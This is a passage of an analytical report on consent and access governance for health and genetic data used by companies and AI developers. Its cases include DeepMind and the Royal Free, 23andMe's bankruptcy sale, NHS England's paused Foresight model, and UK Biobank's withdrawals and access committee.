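In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerted doctors to signs of acute kidney injury. In 2016 *New Scientist* revealed how much data was involved.

The hospital argued that patients had given implied consent because the Streams app served their direct care. But DeepMind received the records to test whether Streams was safe before doctors used it, and most of the patients had no kidney injury. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found in July 2017 that the hospital had broken the law. Patients would not reasonably have expected this use, and the hospital had not told them enough about it.

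The ICO imposed no fine and let Streams continue, but it required the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an outside audit. It found against the hospital alone, because the hospital was the controller and DeepMind was processing the records on its behalf. A custodian that brings in a company as a contractor may therefore carry the legal blame for the arrangement. A later compensation claim against Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients failed, and the Court of Appeal upheld that result in 2024.

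DeepMind's contract with the Royal Free ruled out training AI on patient records, though the case is often remembered for that. TechYes' *Google deepmind royal free 2015 data deal ico ruling illegal* notes that the contract also barred DeepMind from sharing the data with Google. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. In 2018 it announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The legal limit held because the hospitals involved had to agree to new contracts, but many people had understood the separation from Google as a lasting promise.

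In October 2019 *Science* reported that whistleblowers had accused the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics centre near Cambridge, of commercialising a gene chip developed with DNA from hundreds of African people. A gene chip tests a sample for many known genetic variants at once. African universities had supplied the samples for research. The complaint was that neither the participants' consent nor the agreements with those universities covered a commercial product.

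Stellenbosch University in South Africa asked for its samples back. The institute denied wrongdoing, and the case remains an allegation because no court or regulator ruled on it. The dispute changed no laws, but it illustrates a weakness in transfer agreements. The African universities had dealt with a non-profit research institute and depended on it to tell them when its work became commercial.

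### Change of owner

23andMe sold home DNA tests to about 15 million people. It asked customers separately whether it could use their data for research, and about 80 per cent agreed. In 2018 the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 23andMe and obtained exclusive rights to use its data to find drug targets. The research consent allowed work with outside companies, and the deal excluded data from customers who had declined. Some who had agreed were still surprised, because they had bought the test to learn about their ancestry. 23andMe kept closer to what it had told people than the custodians in the other disputes here.

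The harder problem came when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its privacy statement had warned that customers' information could pass to a new owner in a bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law lets a company sell personal data on terms consistent with its privacy policy, so the warning mattered legally even though few customers would have read it. HIPAA does not protect data that people give directly to such a company.

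More than half of the states objected to 23andMe's sale of its customers' genetic data, and 27 of them sued jointly with the District of Columbia. They argued that a company should not sell genetic data without each person's express consent. The court appointed an independent ombudsman to examine the sale. By June 2025, about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete their data. Regeneron, a drug company, won the first auction at $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then outbid it with $305 million.

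The judge approved the sale to TTAM that month. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policies, continue letting customers delete their data and withdraw from research, and restrict any later sale of genetic data. Senators had introduced a bill to strengthen the protection of genetic data in bankruptcy. Customers' protection came mostly from the buyer's commitments and pressure from the states, so a different bidder might have offered less.

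Chatbot conversations raise the same question. In December 2026, Character.AI, a bankrupt AI companion service, announced that adult users' data would pass to the winning bidder for its platform if the court approved.

For the invented cohort, it matters who the recipient is from the day of the transfer for as long as the data or model exists. A transfer agreement can require the developer to seek permission before a change of ownership, which a consent form cannot do because a bankruptcy court will look first at what the company reserved the right to do.

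### A model as the new purpose

England's attempts to centralise GP records for research failed twice. A scheme launched in 2021 collapsed within weeks, according to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO by the campaign group medConfidential. During the pandemic, however, the NHS began collecting coded GP records under emergency legal powers, for Covid-19 purposes only. It did not ask patients for consent, though it left out those who had registered an objection with their GP.

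Researchers at University College London and King's College London used these records, linked to hospital and other data, to train a model called Foresight. It learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history the way a chatbot predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* reports that the data covered 57 million people and more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that the project used Llama 2, a general-purpose model that Meta had released openly.

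Foresight came under an umbrella agreement for research on Covid-19 and cardiovascular disease, and had no data agreement of its own. The umbrella agreement was run by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research institute HDR UK, and the centre's own board considered individual proposals. The board approved Foresight in December 2023, according to HDR UK's *Foresight*, but the work attracted wide notice only when the institutions publicised it in May 2025.

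The British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), which represent doctors, then objected through their joint IT committee. They said they had not known anyone was using the Covid-19 records to train an AI model. The RCGP wanted to be sure that data were not "being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the ICO.

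NHS England paused the project, and its data protection officer began a review. According to the minutes of the Advisory Group on Data (2025), which advises NHS England on requests for data, NHS England had already told the researchers not to start new projects under the umbrella agreement. It sent the last proposals to the advisory group instead. medConfidential says the group did not support most of these proposals when it first saw them, although HDR UK had already approved them.

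#### The project's defence

The project's supporters said that the records carried no names or addresses, and that both the records and the trained model stayed inside NHS England's secure environment. They also said that only approved researchers had access, that Amazon Web Services and Databricks, which supplied the cloud computing, saw neither the data nor the model, and that members of the public had helped to review the project. The British Heart Foundation added that the model was restricted to Covid-related research.

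Most of this concerns security, and nobody has shown that a record leaked. The claim that the data were anonymous is weaker. medConfidential points out that the records kept the dates of medical events, so the dates on which a woman had three children would almost certainly single her out. The Icelandic court made much the same point about ages and occupations in 2003.

The doctors' main complaint was about purpose, and the project's own descriptions contain evidence for and against it. HDR UK mentioned the pandemic in the title of its summary and promised predictions about Covid-19, but it also described "a single model for all diseases in all individuals" that might one day simulate clinical trials. NHS England listed expanding beyond Covid-related research as one of the team's aims. The researchers evidently knew they would need further permission for that.

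Both positions are understandable. Training on whole medical histories probably makes a model better at predicting who will become seriously ill with Covid-19, so the wider training can be seen as a means to the permitted end. But the same training also produces a model that can predict heart attacks. In an ordinary study the approved question limits what anyone can learn from the results, but here it limited only what the researchers were allowed to ask. Approval for a named purpose therefore restricts a general model much less than an ordinary study, unless the custodian also controls how people use the model afterwards.

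Foresight's training data excluded people who had declined to share their GP records, but that opt-out did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries, according to ZME Science. The researchers also could not remove one person's record from the trained model.

#### Where it stands in 2026

The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through a critic, medConfidential. Its *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO treated NHS England, not HDR UK, as the controller, and that the ICO accepted the description of Foresight as a Covid-19 project because NHS England had accepted it from HDR UK. medConfidential disputes both conclusions. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) records that in September 2025 the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model.

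In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed. They had trained several versions of the model, one on the full dataset, and tested the model's predictions of Covid-19 outcomes. When NHS England paused their access, they had not yet asked to take even summary results out of the secure environment. medConfidential reasonably asks what the confident announcements of 2025 were based on. Foresight remains paused, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the team has not submitted the project for approval through the normal process.

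Meanwhile, a new legal direction in 2026 loosened the rule on the underlying pandemic GP records, allowing their reuse, including by UK Biobank (medConfidential, *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you*, 2026). UK Biobank's volunteers had agreed to have their health records linked, so they have less reason to be surprised than the 57 million people whose records were used to train Foresight. medConfidential still objects, because the NHS collected the records on a promise that GPs had no say in changing.

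NHS England could stop Foresight at a few weeks' notice because the data, the model and the computers were all in an environment it controlled.

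## What surveys, experiments and withdrawals show about consent to commercial use

Doctors' organisations and campaigners objected to Foresight, but its researchers had consulted very few of the 57 million people whose records trained it. Researchers can learn what people in that position think by surveying them, offering them choices in experiments, or counting how many leave a study after bad news. These methods give very different results. In British surveys, a quarter or more of the public opposes commercial use of health data even for research. Yet in the month after the government announced that UK Biobank data were on sale in China, only about one volunteer in 2,700 left.

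### What people tell surveyors

While care.data was still on hold, the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research, commissioned Ipsos MORI to study commercial access. For *The One-Way Mirror* (2016), the company interviewed 2,017 adults across Great Britain in their homes in late 2015 and held sixteen workshops with 246 people.

Of the adults interviewed, 54 per cent supported companies using their health data for health research and 26 per cent opposed it. Ipsos MORI then asked half the sample to choose between research by companies and possibly no research, and 61 per cent chose research by companies. It asked the other half to choose between asking patients' permission, even if some research was lost, and going ahead without always asking. In that half, 54 per cent wanted the NHS to ask and 34 per cent preferred to go ahead with the research. Both questions described the data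 as anonymised, so many people wanted a say even over records that did not name them.

The purpose of the research mattered more than whether a company carried it out. People rated a study of a drug's side effects almost equally acceptable whether a public regulator or a drug company ran it (3.65 and 3.55 on a five-point scale). But only 26 per cent supported insurers using NHS data to set health insurance prices by area, and 44 per cent opposed it.

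Ipsos MORI also tested safeguards on five separate groups of about 400 people. In the group that heard about no safeguard, 49 per cent agreed with commercial access. The other groups each heard about one safeguard, and agreement ranged from 56 per cent for anonymity to 64 per cent for controlled access. The differences between safeguards were not statistically significant. People seem to have been reassured that there was some protection without having a firm view on which kind worked, so surveys are a poor guide to choosing between an access committee and an airlock.

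About 17 per cent of Ipsos MORI's respondents did not want companies to have the data under any circumstances. Asked for their main reason, 20 per cent of this group said companies could not be trusted to store data safely and 18 per cent objected to profit from NHS data. Only 2 per cent chose the risk that someone might re-identify them. This supports Wiertz and Boldt's point that people care about which purposes they support as well as about leaks.

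The 2015 interviews did not cover AI, but several recent surveys do. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,093 adults in March 2026. Understanding Patient Data, a British initiative that tracks attitudes to the use of health records, surveyed 1,279 people that May for its *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. The Health Foundation commissioned a poll of more than 7,000 people, reported in THIIS's *Health Foundation reveals 57 per cent of the public would share*.

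| Survey | Use of the data | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos MORI, late 2015 | Health research by companies | 54% |
| Ipsos MORI, late 2015 | Pricing of health insurance | 26% |
| THIIS, undated | Developing AI for the NHS, with data on long-term illness | 57% |
| King's College London, March 2026 | Training AI on NHS data that could identify the person | 41% of men, 24% of women |
| King's College London, March 2026 | Training AI on NHS data that could not | 49% of men, 32% of women |
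| Understanding Patient Data, May 2026 | Developing AI and digital tools | 35% |
| Understanding Patient Data, May 2026 | NHS partnerships with technology companies | 35% |

The rows do not form a trend, because each survey asked a different sample a different question. The Health Foundation asked about AI for the NHS, which probably helps explain its high figure. The same respondents were less willing to share some other kinds of data, such as sexual health information (44 per cent). None of the surveys asked about a frontier developer training a general-purpose model. The closest are the two rows at 35 per cent, and the figure might be lower for a developer with no NHS partnership.

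De-identification raises support only a little, by eight percentage points among both men and women in the King's survey and by 11 in a study cited by Understanding Patient Data. Consent may matter at least as much. In *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, about 65 per cent of respondents were comfortable with AI developers using their personal health data with consent, while 53 per cent were uncomfortable with the use of de-identified data without it.

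People are more accepting of data reuse when it has a specific medical aim. In *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, a set of British interviews and discussions, participants supported training AI on de-identified records to predict strokes, even under an opt-out system. Their conditions included transparency, a clear health benefit and a real chance to refuse. Most had a personal connection with stroke, so they were a sympathetic group. The health-benefit condition would be hard for a general-purpose model to meet.

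### What people choose when researchers vary the offer

People may join a biobank without liking all its terms, so approving of an arrangement in a survey is different from consenting to it. Researchers in eMERGE, a network of American medical centres that link DNA collections to medical records, designed an experiment around this difference. In earlier studies, people who could compare types of consent had tended to prefer the restrictive ones, but a real biobank usually offers only one type.

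The researchers mailed a survey to 90,000 patients, or parents of patients, at 11 centres and randomly assigned each person one of three descriptions of an imaginary biobank. In the first, participants would choose which types of medical research could use their health information, and outside researchers would have to apply for access. In the second, outside researchers would still have to apply, but participants would have to agree to all types of medical research. The third required the same broad agreement and put the information in an online database that anyone could open.

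Of the 13,000 people who replied, 66 per cent (weighted to match the population) were willing to join. This figure did not differ between the three groups, so neither broad consent nor open access put people off. But 86 per cent would want to know what would happen if a researcher misused their information.

This experiment is good evidence that wide terms need not harm recruitment, but weaker evidence of what people want. The decision was hypothetical, and only 15.8 per cent of eligible patients replied, probably those friendlier to research. The experiment also could not isolate the effect of commercial access, because no group considered a biobank closed to companies. Both controlled-access descriptions listed companies among the bodies that could apply, and the open database excluded nobody.

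*To share or not to share* (2011) describes a smaller trial that used real decisions. Researchers randomly assigned consent forms to 323 adults who were joining one of six genome studies at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. The forms gave participants different amounts of choice about who could see their genomic data. At a follow-up visit, staff explained all the options and let people change their decision.

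Before that visit, 83.9 per cent had agreed to public release of their data. Afterwards, 53.1 per cent chose public release, 33.1 per cent chose a database with controlled access, and 13.7 per cent refused to share. Part of the drop occurred because the traditional form had offered no choice about sharing. Only one person declined to take part in the genome research because of concerns about data sharing.

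The results of the two experiments are consistent. People who value a study will join it on broad terms if those are the only terms, but many of them will choose narrower ones when someone explains the alternatives. A high sign-up rate for broad consent is therefore weak evidence that participants would have chosen it over other options. Surveys that present the options side by side support this. *Genes, cells, and biobanks* cites a 2016 study of a nationally representative American sample in which nearly 44 per cent found blanket consent unacceptable and 38 per cent thought it the worst of the options.

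### Dynamic consent in use

Dynamic consent, which lets people change their choices after joining a study, should show whether they want to keep choosing. Its longest test is the CHRIS study in Val Venosta, a rural district of northern Italy, which has used it since 2011. According to *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022), the study team's own account, participants answer a series of questions on screen at their first visit. Some answers are a condition of joining, and the rest are optional choices that people can change later online or by telephone.

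The study's recruitment goal was 10,000 adults, and 13,393 joined. Of these, 99.69 per cent agreed to let research partners use their coded data under a binding transfer agreement, and 98.58 per cent agreed to sharing through databases open to the scientific community. Between 2011 and 2018, only 22 people changed any of their choices.

The choices still seem to have been useful. In a 2014 survey of a subsample, participants valued being able to change their minds. They also did not agree to everything. When the form asked what should happen to their data and samples after death or incapacity, more than 13 per cent wanted the researchers to anonymise or destroy them. People made choices when the form asked them to, but rarely returned to it on their own initiative.

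CHRIS had advantages that a large national biobank would find hard to copy, such as staff who spoke the local dialect and help from local doctors. Its questions about data sharing also concerned research partners and scientific databases and did not single out companies, so the 99 per cent figure does not show how people in the valley would have answered a technology firm.

Elsewhere the evidence on take-up is weaker. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* reports that 75 per cent of the participants who agreed to be sent a dynamic consent platform in Australia's ATHENA programme logged on, but this figure excludes everyone who did not agree to receive it. *'CTRL'* describes another Australian platform, which began as an optional supplement to paper consent. Participants heard about it at recruitment and had to register themselves afterwards, so any count of its users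 would partly measure who remembered to sign up.

### How many volunteers left UK Biobank

UK Biobank's volunteers can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Their options range from ending contact with the charity to ending all future research on their data and having their data and samples destroyed. UK Biobank counted 31 confirmed withdrawals after press reports about insurers' use of the data and 166 after reports about researchers in China. It counted another 158 between 23 April 2026, when the marketplace listings became public, and 22 May.

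The count after the listings is the easiest to interpret, because UK Biobank emailed or wrote to all of the roughly 425,000 participants it could still contact. The 158 withdrawals amount to about 1 in 2,700 of them. Another 109 people had asked to withdraw but had not yet confirmed, and nine had decided to stay after hearing more. If all 109 withdrew, the rate would rise to about 1 in 1,600.

UK Biobank confirmed 158 withdrawals in a month, more than it would normally expect in a year. About 2,000 people have withdrawn fully since recruitment, or 100 to 125 a year. Most of the 158 chose the most complete form of withdrawal. UK Biobank calls the recent numbers low, and they are low as a share of the cohort.

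Many more people contacted UK Biobank about the listings than withdrew. It logged 1,716 calls and emails about them in the same month. Before starting a withdrawal, staff offered further information to anyone who might not have seen the official account, which is reasonable but slows people down. By 22 May, UK Biobank had confirmed 146 of the 217 withdrawal requests made by email and only 12 of the 59 made by telephone. A conversation may have reassured some callers, while others may have taken longer to confirm.

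### Acceptance, or a weak signal

One reading of the low withdrawal rate is that volunteers accept how UK Biobank uses their data. They joined to help research, the charity wrote to them directly about what had gone wrong, and they would have lost nothing by leaving. On this reading, only the few hundred who asked to leave objected.

The insurers episode is hard to reconcile with that. In the Ipsos MORI survey, 44 per cent of the public opposed insurers using NHS data for pricing. UK Biobank's volunteers are probably friendlier to data sharing than the public, and the charity gave insurers access for research rather than for setting prices. But even if volunteers were only a quarter as likely as the public to object, about 47,000 of those still contactable would have objected, and 31 withdrew. Many will have missed the newspaper reports, but the gap is still too wide for withdrawals to be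 a measure of disapproval.

An objector has good reasons to stay. Leaving does not undo past use in finished analyses, trained models or downloaded copies. Until 2024, UK Biobank let researchers download de-identified data, and those with projects under way could keep their copies until the project's three-year term ended. In June 2026 its Oversight Committee was still recommending ways to ensure researchers had deleted old copies. Withdrawal also can't be limited to one kind of use, so someone who objects only to insurers has to stop contributing to cancer research too.

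Others may not know their options, or may think they have already opted out. Most people have limited awareness of who can use health data and what choices they have, according to Understanding Patient Data's *State of the Nation* (2026). In its tracker, 27 per cent of respondents thought they had opted out of sharing their NHS data, while the national opt-out rate was 5.62 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the survey covered the whole UK and some people may have been thinking of an objection registered with their GP. But it suggests that most people who thought they had opted out had not.

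The same tracker shows that people's stated intentions are only loosely related to what they do. Of those who remembered news about UK Biobank in May 2026, 29 per cent said it made them more likely to opt out of sharing their data or to stay opted out. A larger share, 43 per cent, said it made them more supportive of the use of patient data, though some may have been thinking of stories about medical discoveries.

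CHRIS offers a partial check on these explanations. Its participants could change a single answer online without leaving the study, and hardly anyone did, so the difficulty of withdrawing cannot be the whole reason so few people act. Either CHRIS participants were content, which is plausible because they had answered each question explicitly, or people seldom revisit their decisions. The second explanation would apply more strongly to UK Biobank, where volunteers signed a single broad form between 2006 and 2010.

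It is also uncertain what those who stayed thought they were agreeing to. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that participants were assured from 2006 to 2021 that UK Biobank would share only anonymised data. He argues that this promise does not hold.

The evidence suggests that withdrawal is a weak signal of participants' views. The low rate rules out mass revulsion, since some people felt strongly enough to leave and the rest could have done the same, but it does not show approval. The 158 withdrawals after the listings were also a response to a security failure. Only the 31 after the reports about insurers concern a commercial use that UK Biobank had approved, and none of the counts concerns AI.

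### Consent forms that never mention AI

The university with the hypothetical cohort could announce the frontier developer's request in a newsletter and remind participants that they may withdraw, but a low number of withdrawals would be poor evidence of agreement. UK Biobank's figures suggest that only a handful of participants would withdraw over almost any use, including one that most of them disliked.

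To find out whether participants agree, the university has to ask them a yes-or-no question. The usual objection is cost, which is fair if the custodian has to ask before every project but much weaker for a rare and large change of use. UK Biobank sent about 313,000 emails in four days and posted about 112,000 letters within the following week. The Oversight Committee thought that too slow for news of a breach, but it would be quick enough for a decision about training a model. Silence should count as a refusal of the new use, while the health research people originally agreed to continues as before.

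Going by the survey figures, perhaps a third to a half of participants might agree, and they would not be representative of the cohort. If men and women agreed at the rates found in the King's survey for data that could not identify them, a cohort with equal numbers of each would produce a training set that was about 60 per cent male. The developer would have to correct for that or accept a model that had learned less about women's health. This is a drawback of asking for consent, and some researchers will see it as an argument for an opt-out.

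Custodians of records from a whole population may have no alternative to an opt-out. For each of four common uses of AI, between 58 and 63 per cent of people in the King's survey thought the NHS should tell them in advance and let them opt out. Those questions were about using AI in care rather than training AI on records, but people are unlikely to expect less notice when the records leave the health service. In the tracker, 36 per cent of respondents didn't know they could opt out, so a custodian can't treat the number of registered refusals as the number of people who object.

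New cohorts have an easier task because they can include the question in the original consent form. Offering more choice did not reduce willingness to join in the eMERGE experiment, and almost nobody left the Baylor studies over data sharing. Neither experiment mentioned AI, so a custodian should first test the wording on a small group of real recruits. The form would need to ask separately about tools for a named medical task and general-purpose models, and about use by universities and by companies. People who would gladly help to predict strokes may not want their interviews to train a chatbot, and a single question about "AI research" would not capture that difference.

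## How access committees decide on commercial requests

Volunteers who sign a broad consent form leave the decision about each later project to the custodian. The access committee is often the only body that asks whether a particular company should have the data for a particular purpose.

Most committees do not publish their criteria, decisions or reasons, according to an observation quoted in *Data Access Governance* (2021), a chapter on how custodians release health data. UK Biobank publishes its criteria and a summary of approved projects, so an outsider can follow its process from start to finish. It stopped taking new applications in 2026, after the marketplace listings, and aims to start again late in the year. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) mentions a staged reopening.

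### From registration to contract

Researchers register with UK Biobank before they apply. Under its 2022 access procedures, staff confirm the researcher's employer and look at their publications, aiming to finish within five days. The employer needs a track record of legitimate health-related research, and staff run the names of both the researcher and the employer through sanctions-checking software.

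The applicant then sets out the research question, the methods and the expected value for public health, and names everyone who will work on the project. One team of staff checks that the form is complete. Another, the scientific team, judges whether the project meets the criteria. For a request that involves only data, the scientific team can do one of four things:

- approve the project, and list it for the Access Committee "for information only";
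- return it to the applicant for changes;
- send it to the committee with a recommendation to refuse;
- send it to the committee because it raises unusual, contentious or novel issues.

The committee considers every request for samples or for contact with participants. For data, it decides only the requests that staff refer to it or that a committee member queries from the list. A company's request for data therefore gets close scrutiny only if staff or a committee member notices something odd about it. The committee meets four times a year and includes at least two members of UK Biobank's board. It refers any decision that is not unanimous to the full board.

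Ethics review is also lighter than a newcomer might expect. UK Biobank holds a general ethics approval as a research tissue bank, which covers the projects that use its data. A company needs separate ethics approval only to contact participants. According to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data* (2026), the role of official ethics committees is to scrutinise how biobanks are designed and run. Advice on individual projects comes from Ethox, a bioethics centre at the University of Oxford. Its director attends the Access Committee's meetings, and UK Biobank's Oversight Committee reports that Ethox reviews applications. The Access Committee also refers some applications to an ethics advisory committee or a group of participants.

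The whole process took about 19 weeks in April 2020, according to Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Quick Guide* (2020) for companies developing drugs. The 2022 procedures describe it as taking "a matter of weeks". An applicant who expects a refusal can ask for reconsideration, but after a second refusal must wait a year before resubmitting the same proposal, unless the committee allows a revised version.

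After approval, the applicant has 90 days to sign the material transfer agreement and pay the fees, which UK Biobank sets to recover its costs. Universities and drug companies sign the same agreement, and neither can negotiate it. UK Biobank's reason is fairness, but the rule also prevents rich applicants from bargaining the terms down. The drawback is that a standard contract has no terms for unusual recipients. However, UK Biobank can attach conditions to its approval, and the contract allows the recipient to do only what UK Biobank approved. Any limit designed for an AI developer would probably have to be one of those conditions.

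In return for access, recipients must try to publish their findings within six months of finishing the project, and must give UK Biobank the results and the methods behind them so that others can use them. UK Biobank claims no share in an invention unless its owner uses it to unreasonably restrict health research or health care, in which case UK Biobank can demand a licence that other researchers may use. As of 2022, it had never done so.

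A drug company can accept these terms because it can patent a treatment and still share the statistics that led to it. For an AI developer, the valuable result may be the trained model, and sharing that would be a much bigger concession.

### A wide test and a short form

Staff ask of every applicant whether the project is health-related research in the public interest, and they check that it fits the consent participants gave. UK Biobank calls this consent the "cornerstone" of its activities but does not use it as its main lawful basis under data protection law, so the British rule about asking for consent again probably does not bind it. Enforcing the limits in the consent form therefore depends heavily on the access process.

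The test is broad, and staff do not see it as their job to second-guess the science unless a proposal is "potentially untenable, absurd or unethical". UK Biobank's *Completing your data access application form* asks applicants to explain why the project is health-related and why it is in the public interest, in up to 2,000 characters each. Research on methods qualifies if the applicant explains how the methods could improve health research. An AI developer could easily answer both questions truthfully by saying that its model would give better medical answers.

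medConfidential's *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026) argues that a committee cannot weigh what nobody asked the applicant. It reports that the public version of the form shrank from three and a half pages to one in 2025, while applications to NHS England for patient data can run to tens of pages. The campaign group presents the question on health relevance as little more than a box to tick. The guidance shows that UK Biobank wants an explanation as well, but it is still one the applicant writes about its own intentions.

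The group also looked at four approved projects, chosen largely at random. One company had gone bankrupt, another seemed to have changed its business, and a third looked superficially fine. The fourth applicant's website offered AI services to customers in finance, insurance and retail, and the firm appeared to have two employees and a registered address at a house in California. Four projects are too few to show how common such cases are, and none of this proves misuse. But a look at the fourth applicant's website would have been enough to flag it, and it is not clear from the public record whether staff looked or what they concluded.

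medConfidential says that AI start-ups and firms working on longevity seem to have driven much of the recent growth in registrations. It also says that UK Biobank went on approving projects between July 2024 and mid-2025 without listing them on its website. If so, participants could not have known for about a year which companies had just gained access.

### From a stated hypothesis to open exploration

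When UK Biobank opened in 2012, researchers asked a specific question and received the data needed to answer it. In 2016 and 2017 the Access Committee agreed to let them request broad sets of data and search for patterns, because genetic data for the cohort were about to become available. The Oversight Committee describes this as a move from "hypothesis-testing" to "hypothesis-generating" research.

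The change had a good scientific reason. A genome-wide study compares the DNA of people with and without a disease at a very large number of points, and the researchers do not know in advance which ones will matter. A committee that required applicants to name a gene would have prevented the work the data suited best.

The change also widened what each approval permitted. Under the old approach, a team studying whether smoking raises the risk of an irregular heartbeat would have received records on smoking, heart rhythm and a few other factors, and would have lacked the data it needed if it later wanted to study dementia. Under the new approach, a team may hold records on most aspects of participants' health, so its research is limited by the description in its application, which can be broad, rather than by the data it holds.

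Other rules add to the effect. UK Biobank lets researchers extend a project's scope if the new work is consistent with the original. Projects last at least three years, and researchers can renew them repeatedly for up to three years at a time. Most researchers ask for data on the whole cohort. Applications from abroad, particularly the United States, rose substantially after the change. By 2024, tens of thousands of researchers had downloaded data for several thousand projects.

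UK Biobank now tells applicants that hypotheses are "not essential", which makes it harder for a committee to object that an AI project has none. Machine learning fits this arrangement well, since training finds whatever patterns improve prediction. An application to train a model on most of the dataset would look much like other exploratory research. The scope must still be definable, which should rule out a model meant to do everything.

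### The insurers dispute

Before it began recruiting, UK Biobank promised on its website that insurers would not see any individual's results or "be allowed access to anonymised data", according to the Guardian's *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*. The promise stayed online until February 2006. The leaflets and consent forms that volunteers received from that year said that private firms could use anonymised data for health-related research. That provision did not mention insurers.

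In November 2023 the *Observer* reported that UK Biobank had supplied data to insurance companies several times between 2020 and 2023. In *Asserting the public interest in health data*, Metcalf and Sadowski describe the approved projects as attempts to build tools that assess disease risk and predict who will fall ill.

Sir Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied the same day. He argued that the data were de-identified, that participants had consented to commercial research and that the insurers' projects were health-related research in the public interest. Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data without volunteers' knowledge* (2023) quotes him calling the report "extremely misleading" about what volunteers had been told. In Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank responds to claim it shared data with insurance companies*, he says UK Biobank had been "meticulously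 transparent". Asked in Parliament when the assurance about insurers had lapsed, the minister, Viscount Camrose, responded about a different assurance, on identifiable data, which he said still applied, according to Parallel Parliament.

The difference between the two promises explains most of the disagreement. Participants who read only the papers they signed had agreed to commercial health research with no written promise that insurers would be excluded, but those who had followed the public debate before 2006 could reasonably have believed they would be. UK Biobank replaced the wider promise with a narrower one, and nothing in its defence suggests that it told people plainly it had dropped the wider one.

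Metcalf and Sadowski object to the purpose itself, arguing that insurers study health risks largely to price or avoid customers who carry them, so any public benefit would be a by-product. In their view, de-identification does not prevent the harm, because the harm does not depend on finding a volunteer in the data. An insurer can build a tool from the cohort's records and apply it to other people, in any country, using information it gathers elsewhere.

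They also point out that the charity once wrote on its website that it was "virtually impossible" to see an application from the tobacco industry succeeding, although research on smoking is plainly health-related. They read this as an admission that a company's motives matter as well as the topic of its study.

The article argues about likely effects and does not document anyone who lost insurance cover or paid more because of a tool built on UK Biobank data. An insurer's study of disease could also produce findings that doctors use, since it would have the same duty to publish as any other study. But the point about tools seems right, and the committee's test was poorly suited to catching the problem. A committee will say yes if asked whether predicting illness is health research, and it would have to ask what the company intends to do with the prediction to find a reason to object.

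In January 2025 the Access Committee stopped approving insurers. The decision is hard to reconcile with UK Biobank's principle of making no distinction between applicants, and it suggests that the principle cannot hold for every kind of applicant. The same reasoning could apply to a general-purpose AI developer. Even if its research were respectable and its data secure, the committee might reasonably object to how the resulting product would be used.

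### Industry money and the nine-month head start

UK Biobank has promised since it published its first access procedures in 2011 that nobody will have "preferential or exclusive access", but companies that pay for new data get to use them first.

The largest example is the sequencing of all 500,000 participants' whole genomes. In 2019 the public funding agency UK Research and Innovation, the Wellcome Trust and four drug companies (Amgen, AstraZeneca, GSK and Johnson & Johnson) agreed to pay for it, with the companies covering about half of the £200 million cost. Wellcome gave a further £20 million for a cloud platform, because the files were too large to send out. The four companies could use the platform from late 2020, and other researchers from September 2021.

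The 2022 procedures set out the terms for such deals, including laboratory tests on samples that a company pays for:

- The head start lasts nine months, after which every approved researcher can use the new data.
- It begins when UK Biobank releases the code that links the new data to the rest of the cohort's records. The company must apply for this code promptly, within a month of returning the data, so it cannot put off the start.
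- If the work arrives in batches, each batch has its own nine months.
- For laboratory tests on samples, UK Biobank and the company own the resulting data jointly, and the company may use them only for its approved project.

The practice conflicts with the promise less than it first appears to, because the companies get no priority over anything the volunteers had already provided, and the new data would not have existed without the companies' money. A nine-month lead still has value for a firm looking for drug targets, which can file patents during that time. In exchange, academics get a resource that few of them could have paid for.

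A frontier developer might propose a similar deal, paying to transcribe and translate the invented cohort's recorded interviews in return for nine months of exclusive use before other approved researchers get access. This deal would be less balanced, because the developer could train and release a model within the nine months, whereas a drug company that finds a target still has years of work ahead, during which its rivals can examine the same data. The university would also need a clause on what the developer may do with the model, because the sequencing terms cover the return of data to the custodian but not models already trained on it.

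### How often committees say yes

The largest comparable system is the US Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), an NIH archive of genetic and health data from many separate studies. According to *Data Access Governance*, sixteen committees check whether requests fit the limits on each dataset, which usually come from the original consent forms. They can approve a request, reject it or send it back for revision. The European Genome-phenome Archive leaves these decisions to the studies that deposited the data. According to the same chapter, this keeps expert knowledge in the process but makes it hard to check whether the studies handle requests on time.

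In 2013 Erin Ramos and colleagues published the record of a dbGaP committee that had controlled access to data from six genetic studies since 2007. Up to 2011 it received 945 requests and approved 749 (79 per cent). The median time to approval fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011. Just over half of the proposals concerned the diseases the studies were designed to investigate. Another 26 per cent were for developing methods, and 17 per cent were for using the participants as a comparison group in other research.

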